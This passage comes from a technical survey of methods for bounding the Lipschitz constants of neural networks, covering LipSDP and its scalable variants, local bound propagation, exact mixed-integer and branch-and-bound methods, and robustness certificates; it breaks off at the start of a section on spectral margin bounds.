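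LipSDP also matches the best of the methods that need little compute on the other small examples from the previous section. Its value does not change when we rescale hidden units, since the multipliers can be adjusted to compensate. It never exceeds the product bound, because one choice of multipliers reproduces the product exactly, as Syed and Hu point out. LipSDP is therefore at most the rescaled product. It gives the true constant, 1.5, for both diagonal networks, but a million for the network with a dead unit, because the formal constant is that large.

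### Deeper networks

With $K$ weight matrices, each hidden layer gets its own diagonal matrix of multipliers $T_k$. Write $\Delta z_0$ for the difference between the inputs and $\Delta z_k$ for the difference between the outputs of hidden layer $k$. The condition is then

$$\rho\,\|\Delta z_0\|^2-\|W_K\Delta z_{K-1}\|^2\;\ge\;2\sum_{k=1}^{K-1}\Delta z_k^\top T_k\,(W_k\Delta z_{k-1}-\Delta z_k)$$

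for all vectors $\Delta z_0,\dots,\Delta z_{K-1}$. The corresponding matrix has a row for every input and every hidden unit. Unlike SeqLip, the program never splits the network between layers, so it can account for a later layer that undoes an earlier one.

Fazlyab and colleagues proposed three versions of LipSDP. LipSDP-Neuron, described above, has one multiplier for each hidden unit. LipSDP-Layer uses the same multiplier for all units in a layer, which makes it faster but gives a looser bound. LipSDP-Network adds a multiplier for every pair of units, and Fazlyab and colleagues presented it as the most accurate.

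On a computer with nine processor cores and 16 GB of memory, increasing a single hidden layer from 500 to 3,000 units raised the running time of LipSDP-Neuron from 5 to 735 seconds and that of LipSDP-Layer from 3 to 473 seconds. Fazlyab and colleagues split a network of 500 layers with 100 units each into pieces of five layers, and LipSDP-Neuron then took about 12 minutes and LipSDP-Layer about 4.

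In their tests on MNIST classifiers with five hidden layers, LipSDP-Neuron gave smaller bounds than either SeqLip or the averaged bound of Combettes and Pesquet. Its bounds were very close to the norm of the product of the weight matrices. This norm is a lower bound on the formal constant, though not always on the true one, so LipSDP-Neuron's bounds were close to the formal constant of these networks.

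### The error in LipSDP-Network

LipSDP-Network does not always give a valid upper bound. Pauli, Koch and colleagues (2020), in *Training robust neural networks using Lipschitz bounds*, gave a counterexample with two tanh units:

$$f(x)=\tanh(x+1)-\tanh(x-1)-0.5.$$

This network closely approximates the cosine between $-\pi/2$ and $\pi/2$, and its slope at $x=1$ is about −0.93. Yet the constraints of LipSDP-Network hold for every positive $\rho$, however small, so the method certifies that the function is almost constant.

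The mistake is in the constraint on pairs of units with the same activation function, which assumes that $\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2$ lies between 0 and $\Delta y_1-\Delta y_2$. At a single input, the difference between the two units' outputs does lie between 0 and the difference between the values they receive, because both are points on the same curve. This does not carry over to changes between two inputs, as Pauli and colleagues show with two ReLU units. The first receives −1.5 and then 0, so its output does not change. The second receives 0 and then 1, so its output rises by 1. Here $\Delta y_1-\Delta y_2=0.5$ but $\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2=-1$.

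In the tanh network, the two units always receive the same change, so $\Delta y_1-\Delta y_2=0$. The false constraint then forces $\Delta z_1=\Delta z_2$. Since the output depends only on the difference between the two units, this implies that the output never changes. The same error occurs in the ten-unit network, where all ten units receive the same change. LipSDP-Network would therefore certify any positive number as an upper bound, although the true constant is 1.

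The proof is sound without the pair terms. Pauli and colleagues restate the theorem for diagonal multiplier matrices, which covers LipSDP-Neuron and LipSDP-Layer. From here on, LipSDP means LipSDP-Neuron.

### How close LipSDP comes to the formal constant

Wang and colleagues, who named the formal constant, proved that for a network with one hidden layer and one output, the LipSDP bound is at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}\approx1.25$ times the formal constant.

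In such a network, each hidden unit that is on adds a fixed vector to the gradient. If these vectors are the columns of a matrix $A$, the formal constant is the maximum of $\|Ay\|$ over all vectors $y$ of zeros and ones. Substituting $y=\tfrac12(\mathbf 1+s)$, where $\mathbf 1$ is the all-ones vector and every $s_i$ is 1 or −1, gives a quadratic function of the signs. Some of its terms contain only one sign, and multiplying $\mathbf 1$ by an extra sign $s_0$ turns these into products too. This leaves the maximum unchanged, because flipping all the signs, including $s_0$, does not change the norm. The function now depends only on the products $s_is_j$, which form a matrix with ones on the diagonal and no negative eigenvalues. Wang and colleagues relaxed the problem to a semidefinite program by allowing every matrix $X$ with these two properties, whether or not it comes from a vector of signs.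 They proved that this program is the dual of LipSDP, so the two have the same optimal value.

The factor comes from a theorem of Nesterov. Suppose we draw a normally distributed random vector with the optimal $X$ as its covariance matrix and keep only the signs of its entries. The average objective value of these sign vectors is at least $2/\pi$ times the relaxed optimum, so at least one sign vector reaches that value. The relaxation therefore overestimates the squared norm by a factor of at most $\pi/2$, and the norm itself by at most $\sqrt{\pi/2}$.

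No polynomial-time method can guarantee a smaller factor unless P = NP. Wang and colleagues cite a result by Briët and others that it is NP-hard to approximate the maximum of $\|Bs\|$ over sign vectors $s$ within any factor below $\sqrt{\pi/2}$. This problem can be encoded in a network that has two hidden units for each column $b$ of $B$, with incoming weights $b$ and $-b$, and output weights all equal to 1. Turning on the first unit of the $i$-th pair corresponds to $s_i=1$, and turning on the second to $s_i=-1$. The formal constant of this network equals the maximum of $\|Bs\|$.

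The guarantee does not extend to deeper networks, where the squared gradient norm is a polynomial of higher degree in the gates.

Wang and colleagues also wrote a program for perturbations measured by the largest coordinate change and released it in a tool called GeoLIP. For one hidden layer and one output, its bound is within a factor of 1.783 of the corresponding formal constant. They tested it on the score of one class in MNIST classifiers. The last column below multiplies the layer norms that match this measure of distance, so none of the values involve spectral norms.

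| Network | Largest of 200,000 sampled gradients | Formal constant | GeoLIP | Norm product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer, 16 units | 175.24 | 175.24 | 185.18 | 578.54 |
| One hidden layer, 256 units | 307 | too slow to compute | 425 | 2,697 |
| 8 layers, 64 units per hidden layer | 1,131 | too slow to compute | 8,327 | 82 million |

In the smallest network, sampling reached the formal constant, so the true constant has the same value and GeoLIP is 6% above it. For the 8-layer network, GeoLIP took about five and a half minutes per class and gave a bound 9,900 times smaller than the product, so the product is too large by at least that factor. GeoLIP's bound is still 7.4 times the sampled value. Incomplete sampling, the relaxation, and activation patterns that no input produces could all contribute to this gap.

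### Solving the program for larger networks

General-purpose solvers run out of memory on networks much smaller than those used in practice. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Scalability and Memory Efficiency of Semidefinite Programs for Lipschitz Constant*, tried to run LipSDP on a small convolutional MNIST classifier. The matrix had 4,021 rows, and the solver exhausted the server's 528 GB of memory.

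The simplest remedy is to split the network into pieces, as Fazlyab and colleagues did, and bound each piece separately. The bounds can be computed in parallel, but multiplying them reintroduces the slack of the product bound at every cut. For the diagonal pair, cutting between the two matrices raises the bound from 1.5 back to 9.

A better approach uses the fact that each term in the multi-layer condition involves at most two neighbouring layers, so the matrix is zero except in blocks on the diagonal and right next to it. *Chordal Sparsity for Lipschitz Constant Estimation of Deep Neural Networks* (Xue, Lindemann and colleagues, 2022) applies a theorem that a matrix with this pattern has no negative eigenvalues exactly when it is a sum of small matrices that also have none, each covering only two neighbouring layers. The paper's method, Chordal-LipSDP, therefore gives the same bound as LipSDP.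 For a network of 50 layers with 50 units each, it replaces one matrix of 2,452 rows with 49 matrices of about 100 rows.

Xue and colleagues tested their method on random networks of 5 to 50 layers with up to 50 units per layer. It was much faster than LipSDP above about 20 layers, but not always at 10 or fewer, where the overhead of many small constraints can outweigh the savings. They also reported that the bounds improved by at least an order of magnitude when they added the LipSDP-Network terms for pairs of nearby units. However, they acknowledged in a footnote that only the version without these terms certifies the Lipschitz constant.

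### LipDiff: gradient descent instead of a solver

Wang, Hu and colleagues' own method, LipDiff, replaces the matrix constraint with a penalty added to the quantity being minimized. The penalty is proportional to how far the largest eigenvalue of the negated matrix exceeds zero. They proved that the minimum equals LipSDP's if the penalty factor is large enough, and they calculate such a factor from the weights. This allows minimization by gradient descent on a graphics processor. If the eigenvalue is computed exactly, every step yields a valid bound, so the user can stop at any time.

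LipDiff starts with multipliers that reproduce the product bound, then improves on them. When Wang, Hu and colleagues started from random multipliers instead, the bound for the convolutional MNIST classifier was 2,202, compared with 14.76 from the usual start. All the bounds below are for the score of a single class.

| Network | Product | LipSDP | LipDiff |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, one hidden layer of 128 units | 9.31 | 4.82 (55 seconds) | 4.90 (29 seconds) |
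| MNIST, two hidden layers of 512 units | 17.29 | 7.43 (11 minutes) | 7.76 (4 minutes) |
| MNIST, convolutional | 24.79 | out of memory | 14.76 (3 minutes) |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 35.45 | out of memory | 14.82 (46 minutes) |

A variant that computes the eigenvalues exactly at every step lowered the third bound to 13.08 in about nine minutes. For the network with two hidden layers, a second general-purpose solver returned 7.38, below the 7.43 in the table. At most one of these values can be the true minimum, and a value below the minimum may not be a valid bound, so the validity of a certificate also depends on the solver's numerical accuracy.

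Wang, Hu and colleagues then applied LipDiff to AlexNet, trained on ImageNet. They could not treat the whole network at once, so they applied LipDiff to groups of layers. It lowered the bound from 2,887, the product of the norms, to 2,355 for the last three convolutional layers, and from 67.8 to 22.4 for the three fully connected layers at the end. Together, these reductions lower the bound for the whole network by 73%. For the first two convolutional layers, the bound still uses the product of their norms.

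The matrix for the convolutional part had 140,609 rows, too many to compute its largest eigenvalue exactly. Wang, Hu and colleagues estimated it with the Lanczos algorithm, an iterative method whose estimates approach the true value from below. The penalty may therefore be too small, so 2,355 is a good estimate but not a certified bound. Without this part, the improvement would be a factor of three.

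### One layer at a time

The block structure also allows a solver to go through the network layer by layer. Xu and Sivaranjani (2024), in *ECLipsE*, showed that the large matrix condition is equivalent to a sequence of small ones. In the notation that Syed and Hu use, start with $M_1=I$, choose a diagonal matrix $\Lambda_k$ for each hidden layer, and compute

$$M_{k+1}=2\Lambda_k-\Lambda_kW_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\Lambda_k.$$

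If every $M_k$ has only positive eigenvalues, then

$$L(f)^2\le\|W_KM_K^{-1}W_K^\top\|_2.$$

If the input changes by a vector of length at most 1, the slope restriction implies that the resulting change $\Delta z$ in the output of hidden layer $k$ lies in the ellipsoid $\Delta z^\top M_{k+1}\Delta z\le1$. The recursion carries an ellipsoid from one layer to the next and so retains some information about direction, whereas the product bound carries only a radius.

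To see why the ellipsoid is valid, suppose that it holds for the previous layer, and let $a=W_k^\top\Lambda_k\Delta z_k$. By the slope restriction, $\Delta z_k^\top\Lambda_k\Delta z_k\le a^\top\Delta z_{k-1}$. Therefore

$$\Delta z_k^\top M_{k+1}\Delta z_k\le2a^\top\Delta z_{k-1}-a^\top M_k^{-1}a\le\Delta z_{k-1}^\top M_k\Delta z_{k-1}\le1,$$

where the middle step is completing the square.

The best choices of $\Lambda_k$ would give exactly LipSDP's bound, but finding them all together means solving the original large problem. ECLipsE instead chooses them one layer at a time, solving a small semidefinite program at each layer to minimize $\|W_{k+1}M_{k+1}^{-1}W_{k+1}^\top\|_2$, and never revises earlier choices. With one hidden layer, this is the same as LipSDP. In deeper networks it can be looser, since the best choice for the next layer is not always the best for the output.

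A faster version, ECLipsE-Fast, needs no semidefinite program. It uses the formula

$$\Lambda_k=\frac{1}{\|W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top\|_2}\,I,$$

and its bound never exceeds the product of spectral norms. For $n$ hidden layers of $m$ units, Xu and Sivaranjani give costs proportional to $n^4m^4$ for LipSDP, $nm^4$ for ECLipsE and $nm^3$ for ECLipsE-Fast. Doubling the depth thus multiplies the cost of LipSDP by 16, but only doubles the cost of the other two.

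The tests used random networks with 2 to 100 layers. At 80 units per layer and a limit of 15 minutes, LipSDP stopped working at around 30 layers, while ECLipsE and ECLipsE-Fast handled all depths. Where LipSDP finished, ECLipsE's bound was very close to LipSDP's. ECLipsE-Fast took 16 seconds for 50 layers of 1,000 units, but ECLipsE failed to finish within 30 minutes once the width reached 300, because the computation it needs grows with the fourth power of the width.

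Xu and Sivaranjani also compared their methods with LipSDP-Layer on 100-layer networks, splitting the networks into pieces of 3, 5 or 10 layers for LipSDP-Layer. ECLipsE-Fast gave smaller bounds in less time for all three piece sizes. On three-layer MNIST classifiers, all the methods gave similar bounds, so the main reason to choose one over another is speed.

LipDiff did badly in their tests on deep random networks, returning values 10 to 100 times the product bound, and 10,000 to a million times for some networks with 50 layers. This is surprising for a method that starts from the product. One possible reason is that the penalty factor grows with the product of the squared layer norms, so in a deep random network it magnifies even a tiny error in the eigenvalue. LipDiff's good results come from trained networks with few layers.

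### Better formulas without a solver

Syed and Hu looked for other closed-form choices of $\Lambda_k$. Any positive diagonal matrix is allowed as long as $\Lambda_k^{-1}-\tfrac12W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top$ has only positive eigenvalues. In particular, one can multiply the ECLipsE-Fast choice by any number $c$ between 0 and 2.

For the ten-unit network, the bound is $\sqrt{50/c}$. ECLipsE-Fast uses $c=1$, which gives 7.07, and as $c$ approaches 2 the bound approaches 5, the value of LipSDP. But if we change the signs so that every unit adds to the output, $c=1$ gives the exact constant of 10, and the bound grows without limit as $c$ approaches 2. The best $c$ depends on the next weight matrix, which ECLipsE-Fast does not use when it chooses $\Lambda_k$.

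Another of Syed and Hu's formulas replaces the spectral norm with sums of absolute values along the rows of $W_kM_k^{-1}W_k^\top$. These sums take less computation and give each unit its own multiplier. Since no formula is best for all networks, they recommend combining several. Every choice gives a valid bound, so one can keep the smallest. They report that the combination consistently improves on ECLipsE-Fast.

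The size of the full program remains a problem in applications. In *Scalable Incremental Robustness Analysis of Neural Network Feedback Systems*, Wang, Seiler and colleagues (2026) study control systems that contain a neural network. They note that semidefinite conditions for such systems typically grow with the total number of neurons. The usual alternative, replacing the network with a single Lipschitz bound, discards information about how the network interacts with the rest of the system. The paper combines the two approaches to obtain conditions whose size depends only on the widths of the last two layers.

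### What the biases would add

None of these methods uses the biases, so none can give a bound below the formal constant. In deep, wide random networks, the formal constant is far above the true one, and a faster solver would not close that gap.

For the MNIST classifier with 128 hidden units, LipSDP's bound was 4.82, about three times the largest gradient norm (1.57) that Wang, Hu and colleagues found at 500,000 random inputs. The network has one hidden layer and they bounded a single output, so the $\sqrt{\pi/2}$ guarantee applies and the formal constant is at least $4.82/1.25\approx3.85$. The relaxation therefore accounts for at most a factor of 1.25 of the gap. The remaining factor, at least about 2.4, must come from activation patterns that no input produces or from steeper inputs that the random search missed. Random sampling is a weak way to search 784 dimensions, so these two causes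 cannot be separated from the data.

An extra constraint can lower the bound only if the existing constraints don't already imply it. LipDiff's derivation, for instance, adds a valid upper limit on how much each unit's output can change, but Wang, Hu and colleagues proved that this limit leaves LipSDP's optimum unchanged, because the existing constraints already imply it.

In the ten-unit network, the biases do add information. Unit $i$ switches on at $x=i$. When the input rises by $\Delta x$, unit $i$'s output rises by the length of the part of that step that lies above $i$. Units that switch on later therefore never change more than units that switch on earlier:

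$$\Delta x\ge\Delta z_1\ge\Delta z_2\ge\dots\ge\Delta z_{10}\ge0.$$

The output changes by $(\Delta z_1-\Delta z_2)+(\Delta z_3-\Delta z_4)+\dots+(\Delta z_9-\Delta z_{10})$. No bracket is negative, and their sum is at most $\Delta z_1 \le \Delta x$, so the Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which is its true value. LipSDP uses only the weaker fact that each $\Delta z_i$ lies between 0 and $\Delta x$. This allows the five units with a plus sign to change by $\Delta x$ while the other five do not change, which gives a bound of 5.

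The units of a trained network have different incoming weights, so their biases do not put them in a simple order like this. Biases are easier to use when the inputs are restricted to a small region, because many units are then always on or always off.

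## Local Lipschitz constants and exact computation

In a small region around one input, many ReLU units are always on or always off. Their entries in the Jacobian formula's diagonal matrices are therefore fixed at 1 or 0, and only the entries for the other units can take either value. The biases help determine which units are fixed, so local methods use information that the product bound does not use.

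In the ten-unit network with alternating signs, units 1 to 4 are always on over the interval from 4.5 to 6.5, units 7 to 10 are always off, and only units 5 and 6 can switch. The first four contribute $1-1+1-1=0$ to the slope, unit 5 adds between 0 and 1, and unit 6 subtracts between 0 and 1. The slope therefore lies between −1 and 1, so the local Lipschitz constant is at most 1, which is its exact value. The table repeats this calculation for wider intervals around 5.5, and the true constant is 1 in every row.

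| Distance from 5.5 | Undecided units | Range of slopes | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | none | exactly 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 5 and 6 | −1 to 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 4 to 7 | −1 to 3 | 3 |
| 3 | 3 to 8 | −3 to 3 | 3 |
| 4 | 2 to 9 | −3 to 5 | 5 |
| 5 | all ten | −5 to 5 | 5 |

Once every unit is undecided, the bound equals the formal global Lipschitz constant, 5.

The local Lipschitz constant equals the largest Jacobian norm in the region only if the region is convex, because the proof follows a straight line between two inputs. Nazarov, Gehret and colleagues (2025) point out in *Stochastic Sample Approximations of (Local) Moduli of Continuity* that Jordan and Dimakis's theorem omits this condition, although its proof uses it. Balls and boxes are convex, so the omission does not affect the methods below.

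The product bound also has a local version. If a unit is off throughout the region, we can delete its row from the weight matrix before it and its column from the one after it. The product of the smaller matrices' spectral norms is a valid local bound, and it never exceeds the original product because deleting rows or columns cannot increase a spectral norm. For the ten-unit network on the interval from 4.5 to 6.5, six units remain and the product falls from 10 to $\sqrt6\cdot\sqrt6=6$. This is still larger than the local Lipschitz constant because the product does not account for cancellation between the units that are always on.

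Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) train classifiers with a local product of this kind in *Training certifiably robust neural networks with efficient local Lipschitz bounds*. They also cap each ReLU's output at a learned threshold. A unit whose input stays above its threshold has a constant output, so its row and column can be removed too.

### Bounding the Jacobian entry by entry

Bound propagation tightens the local bound further by keeping a range for each entry of the Jacobian. It starts with a forward pass to find the units that could be either on or off. If each input coordinate changes by at most $\varepsilon$, the input to a first-layer unit changes by at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of its incoming weights. If the resulting range does not contain zero, the unit is always on or always off. The ranges for later layers follow from those for earlier ones.

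A backward pass then bounds the derivatives. Let $J_k$ be the derivative of the network's output with respect to the input of layer $k$, so that $J_1$ is the full Jacobian. The chain rule gives

$$J_K=W_K,\qquad J_k=J_{k+1}D_kW_k.$$

Suppose that $J_{k+1}$ has two entries, the first between 2 and 3 and the second between −1 and 2. The first unit of layer $k$ is always on, so the first entry's range does not change. The second unit is undecided, so the second entry is multiplied by something between 0 and 1 and still lies between −1 and 2. If an input reaches these units with weights 1 and −2, the derivative with respect to that input lies between $2-4=-2$ and $3+2=5$.

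After the last step, we replace each entry of the Jacobian with the largest absolute value it can take. The norm of the resulting matrix is an upper bound on the local Lipschitz constant. *LipBaB* (Bhowmick, D'Souza and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for every $\ell_p$ distance. Fast-Lip (Weng et al., 2018) uses intervals in this way, and RecurJac (2019) improves on it.

Interval arithmetic ignores how entries depend on each other. Suppose the output has derivatives $a$ and $-a$ with respect to two units that are always on, where $a$ lies between −1 and 1. If an input reaches both units with weight 1, the output's derivative with respect to that input is exactly 0. Interval arithmetic treats $a$ and $-a$ as independent and returns a range from −2 to 2.

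Shi, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Efficiently Computing Local Lipschitz Constants of Neural Networks via Bound Propagation*, keep these connections by using linear functions as bounds instead of fixed numbers. Let an undecided unit have derivative $a$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$, and let its gate $d$ be anywhere from 0 to 1. Then

$$\frac{l\,(u-a)}{u-l}\;\le\;d\,a\;\le\;\frac{u\,(a-l)}{u-l}.$$

For $l=-1.5$ and $u=1.5$, the two lines are 1.5 apart, while the interval from −1.5 to 1.5 has width 3. Shi and colleagues proved that no other pair of lines gives tighter bounds. Their method substitutes these lines layer by layer and takes the extreme values only at the end, so terms can cancel before that. They also showed that RecurJac, which uses looser, constant bounds, is a special case of their method.

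The table gives their average bounds over 100 test images per dataset. They measure distance by the largest coordinate change, so the product does not use spectral norms.

| Network | Product | RecurJac | Linear bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, three layers, 20 units per hidden layer | 3,257 | 1,091 | 688 |
| MNIST, convolutional, four layers | 80,240 | 12,515 | 5,473 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, four layers | 1.7 million | 79,275 | 18,638 |
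| CIFAR-10, convolutional, six layers | 365 million | 12.5 million | 1.05 million |
| TinyImageNet, convolutional, six layers | 87 million | 714,189 | 25,096 |

For the TinyImageNet network in the last row, the local bound is about 3,500 times smaller than the product and takes a little over two minutes to compute. The network may be much steeper away from the test images, so the product does not necessarily overestimate the global constant by that factor. The local bounds may still be too large to be useful. A constant of 1.05 million allows a change of 0.001 in every pixel to move a class score by about 1,000.

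Shi and colleagues report that networks such as ResNets, with tens of convolutional layers, remain difficult for the method. They also warn that the bounds may be much looser for Euclidean distance, because the method bounds each entry separately.

Bounds on separate entries can also show the sign of a derivative. Shi and colleagues trained a network to predict whether a person has a high income, then varied one feature at a time across its full range. For 98 of 100 test examples, they proved that the predicted confidence in a high income never falls as weekly working hours rise. RecurJac could prove this for 95.

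### Exact values from mixed-integer programming

Jordan and Dimakis's LipMIP computes the local constant exactly by writing both the forward and the backward pass as a mixed-integer program. Such a program maximizes a linear function under linear constraints, with some variables restricted to whole numbers. Here, each undecided unit gets a variable $d$ that must be 0 or 1. If the unit receives a value $z$ between $l<0$ and $u>0$, the constraints

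$$l\,(1-d)\le z\le u\,d$$

force $d=1$ when $z$ is positive and $d=0$ when it is negative. The product $p=d\,a$ of a gate and a derivative $a$ between $l'$ and $u'$ also has a linear description:

$$l'd\le p\le u'd,\qquad a-u'(1-d)\le p\le a-l'(1-d).$$

For $d=0$ the first pair of inequalities gives $p=0$, and for $d=1$ the second pair gives $p=a$. These constraints need finite ranges, so LipMIP requires a bounded region and starts with bound propagation. It works for distances measured by the largest coordinate change or by the sum of the absolute changes, since both have linear descriptions.

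The running time is exponential in the worst case, but a solver that stops early still returns a valid upper bound. Letting $d$ take any value between 0 and 1 gives LipLP, a linear program that is much faster to solve and also returns an upper bound.

Jordan and Dimakis used exact values to measure the errors of other estimators. In one test, they compared estimates for classifiers with three hidden layers of 20 units, trained to tell the digit 1 from 7, over boxes that let each pixel change by up to 0.1. In the other, they compared estimates over the whole unit cube for networks with 10 inputs and hidden layers of 20, 30 and 20 units, trained on synthetic data. LipMIP took 69 seconds on average for the digit classifiers and 39 seconds for the networks trained on synthetic data.

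| Method | Error, digits | Error, synthetic data |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sampled gradient | −42% | −33% |
| CLEVER | −37% | +28% |
| LipLP | +39% | +362% |
| Fast-Lip | +63% | +388% |
| LipSDP | +114% | +39% |
| SeqLip | +120% | +99% |
| Product of norms | +213% | +997% |

The two local methods that give upper bounds, LipLP and Fast-Lip, gave tighter bounds than LipSDP on the small boxes and much looser ones on the full cube. LipSDP ignores the region, so its bound doesn't loosen as the region grows. The networks also differed between the two cases, so the size of the region may not explain the whole reversal. Part of the product's error comes from the factor of $\sqrt d$, for $d$ inputs, that converts its Euclidean bound to the distance used in the test.

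Jordan and Dimakis also tracked the exact constant of a small network during training. Both the constant and the absolute errors of the other estimators rose. Penalizing the squared weights, a common form of regularization, gave a larger constant than no regularization. Training on adversarial examples reduced the constant the most. With only a loose upper bound, an experimenter could not be sure whether such differences came from the network or from the estimator.

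### Exact values from branch and bound

Bhowmick and colleagues' algorithm, LipBaB, also handles Euclidean distance. It divides the region into smaller ones and computes an interval bound on the Jacobian for each. It repeatedly splits the region with the largest bound where an undecided unit switches. If a region has no undecided units, the network is linear there and its Jacobian norm is a lower bound on the local Lipschitz constant. The algorithm can discard any region whose upper bound does not exceed the best lower bound.

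On the ten-unit network, two splits are enough to find the local constant on the interval from 3.5 to 7.5, where the bound before splitting is 3. Splitting at 5 gives a bound of 1 on the left and 2 on the right. Splitting the right part at 6 gives a piece from 5 to 6, where no unit switches and the slope is exactly 1, and a piece from 6 to 7.5, where the bound is 1. The slope reaches 1 and no bound exceeds 1, so the local constant is 1. The algorithm had to isolate only one of the interval's five linear pieces.

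To keep the regions simple, LipBaB splits on an undecided unit in the earliest layer that has one. All gates in earlier layers are then known, so the unit switches at a hyperplane in the input space. A linear program checks that both sides contain inputs. If the network has $p$ linear pieces on the starting region, the algorithm creates at most $2p-1$ regions, and usually far fewer. It can also compute the global constant by starting with every unit undecided.

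The largest network in Bhowmick and colleagues' tests had 10 inputs, three hidden layers of 30 units and 3 outputs. For Euclidean distance, with every input between 0 and 0.1, the first interval bound took 0.2 seconds and was 139.8. The bound fell to 28.5 after 26 seconds, and the algorithm reached the exact value, 19.46, after 79 seconds. The first bound was about seven times the exact value, even though it was local. Because the linear solver works with finite precision, it may in rare cases accept an impossible activation pattern, and the result can then exceed the true constant.

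Shi and colleagues combined branch and bound with their linear bounds. For the small MNIST network in their table, this lowered the bound from 688 to 397 within a minute, while LipBaB reached only 948 in the same time. For the convolutional MNIST network, a minute of branching lowered the bound by less than 1%.

LipMIP and LipBaB require ReLU units, but networks designed to have a small Lipschitz constant often use sorting activations such as MaxMin. *ExLipBaB* (Splittgerber, 2026) extends branch and bound to any continuous piecewise linear network, including those with sorting activations or max-pooling. The algorithm first computes the Jacobian norms at a few random points, so it can discard regions before solving any exactly. If it stops early, it returns both an upper and a lower bound.

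### Semidefinite and polynomial programs for a region

LipSDP assumes that the slope between any two points on an activation's graph lies between 0 and 1. In a bounded region, the range can be narrower. Hashemi, Ruths and Fazlyab (2020), in *Certifying Incremental Quadratic Constraints for Neural Networks via Convex Optimization*, use bound propagation to find which values each unit can receive, then compute the smallest and largest slopes there, $\alpha_i$ and $\beta_i$. Their method, LipSDP-Local, replaces LipSDP's inequality for each unit with

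$$(\Delta z_i-\alpha_i\Delta y_i)(\beta_i\Delta y_i-\Delta z_i)\ge0,$$

where $\Delta y_i$ and $\Delta z_i$ are again the changes in the unit's input and output. A tanh unit that receives values between 1 and 2, for example, has slopes between 0.07 and 0.42. For a ReLU unit that is always on, both slopes are 1 and the left-hand side becomes $-(\Delta z_i-\Delta y_i)^2$, so the inequality forces $\Delta z_i=\Delta y_i$. For a unit that is always off, it forces $\Delta z_i=0$.

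The rest of the program is the same as in LipSDP. On the interval from 4.5 to 6.5, the ten-unit network behaves like one with two units of opposite sign, and the bound falls from 5 to 1. In a test on a random ReLU network with two inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units, LipSDP-Local gave smaller bounds than Fast-Lip and LipLP. Xu and Sivaranjani's ECLipsE-Gen-Local adds local information to their layer-by-layer approach.

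Polynomial optimization is another approach. A network's gradient is a polynomial in the slopes of its units, so the Lipschitz constant is the maximum of a polynomial under constraints. As Hashemi and colleagues describe, LiPopt (Latorre and colleagues, 2020) relaxes this problem to a convex one for smooth activations and relies on sparse connections to keep it small. Chen and colleagues extended the idea to ReLU in the same year. A ReLU gate $d$ with input $z$ satisfies

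$$d(d-1)=0,\qquad (d-\tfrac12)\,z\ge0,$$

which makes $d$ equal to 1 for positive $z$ and 0 for negative $z$. Since $z$ includes the bias, these constraints can exclude activation patterns that no input produces, which global LipSDP cannot do.

### Estimates from sampling

Sampled Jacobian norms also give a lower bound on the local constant, and sampling scales better than the other approaches. Nazarov and colleagues tested untrained networks with 64 units per hidden layer and allowed 60 seconds for each. LipMIP could handle 3 hidden layers, LipSDP could handle 9, and sampling with 50,000 points could handle 11. Their sampling method divides the region into parts and takes more samples where it has found large or highly variable gradients. This gave better estimates than uniform sampling.

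CLEVER, another 2018 method by Weng and colleagues, is meant to account for steeper points that sampling misses. It collects the largest gradient norm from each of many batches, fits a distribution from extreme value theory to these maxima, and uses the upper end of the fitted distribution as its estimate. In Jordan and Dimakis's tests, the estimate was 37% too low for the digit classifiers and 28% too high for the synthetic data, so it is not a reliable upper or lower bound. A robustness certificate requires a proven upper bound, which neither CLEVER nor plain sampling provides.

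### How the bounds change as the region grows

If the region lies within a single linear piece, its local Lipschitz constant is the norm of one Jacobian. As the region grows, more units become undecided and the bounds get looser. Shi and colleagues measured this on a three-layer network with 16 inputs and 64 units per hidden layer. The region's radius is the most that any input coordinate may change.

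| Method | Radius 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LipMIP | 15.49 (exact) | 15.71 (exact) | 102.64 (timed out) | 244.47 (timed out) |
| Linear bounds with branching | 15.49 | 15.82 | 16.30 | 32.70 |
| Linear bounds | 15.49 | 16.00 | 17.45 | 40.34 |
| RecurJac | 15.49 | 16.17 | 20.25 | 65.28 |
| LipBaB, about one minute | 15.49 | 17.13 | 30.59 | 56.03 |
| Product of norms | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 | 33.02 |

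At radius 0.01, every local method gives the exact constant, which is less than half the product. At radius 0.2, all except linear bounds with branching give a value larger than the product. The true local constant cannot exceed the product, so these larger values are overestimates. The smaller of the local value and the product is therefore the better bound to use.

The true constant changes much less, at least up to radius 0.1. It cannot decrease as the region grows, so at that radius it lies between 15.71 and 16.30, and RecurJac's bound of 20.25 is at least 24% too high. At radius 0.2, global LipSDP's upper bound, converted to this distance, is 27.27, which is lower than any of the local bounds. The true constant there could be anywhere from 15.71 to 27.27.

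### What a local constant can certify

A robustness certificate can use a local constant instead of the global one if the local constant holds throughout the certified region. This makes the calculation circular, because the certified radius depends on the constant and the constant depends on the radius. Hashemi and colleagues used bisection to find the radius at which the region used to compute the constant matches the region it certifies. For one MNIST image and a ReLU classifier with hidden layers of 100, 50 and 50 units, the global LipSDP bound was 14.38 and certified that no change of up to 0.0277 per pixel could alter the prediction. The local bound was 6.75, which raised the certified change to 0.0589 per pixel.

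Such a certificate applies to only one image, so every new image requires another round of bound propagation and another semidefinite program. A global bound takes one computation and applies to every input, including those the network receives after deployment.

If the input has few dimensions, a local bound can cover all the inputs that matter instead of only those around a single data point. Hashemi and colleagues analysed a network that controls a system with two state variables. Using a more general form of their local constraints, they proved that if the system starts within an elliptical region around its equilibrium, it stays there. For images, covering the input space is impossible in practice, because 784 pixels with values between 0 and 1 would require $10^{784}$ boxes that each allow a change of ±0.05 per pixel.

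## What the loose product means for spectral margin bounds

A generalization bound limits a classifier's error rate on unseen data, using only its weights and its results on the training set. Spectral margin bounds add two terms: the share of training examples whose margin falls below a threshold, and a complexity term proportional to the product of spectral norms divided by that threshold. A large product can push the total above 100%, which makes the bound vacuous.

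### The two bounds

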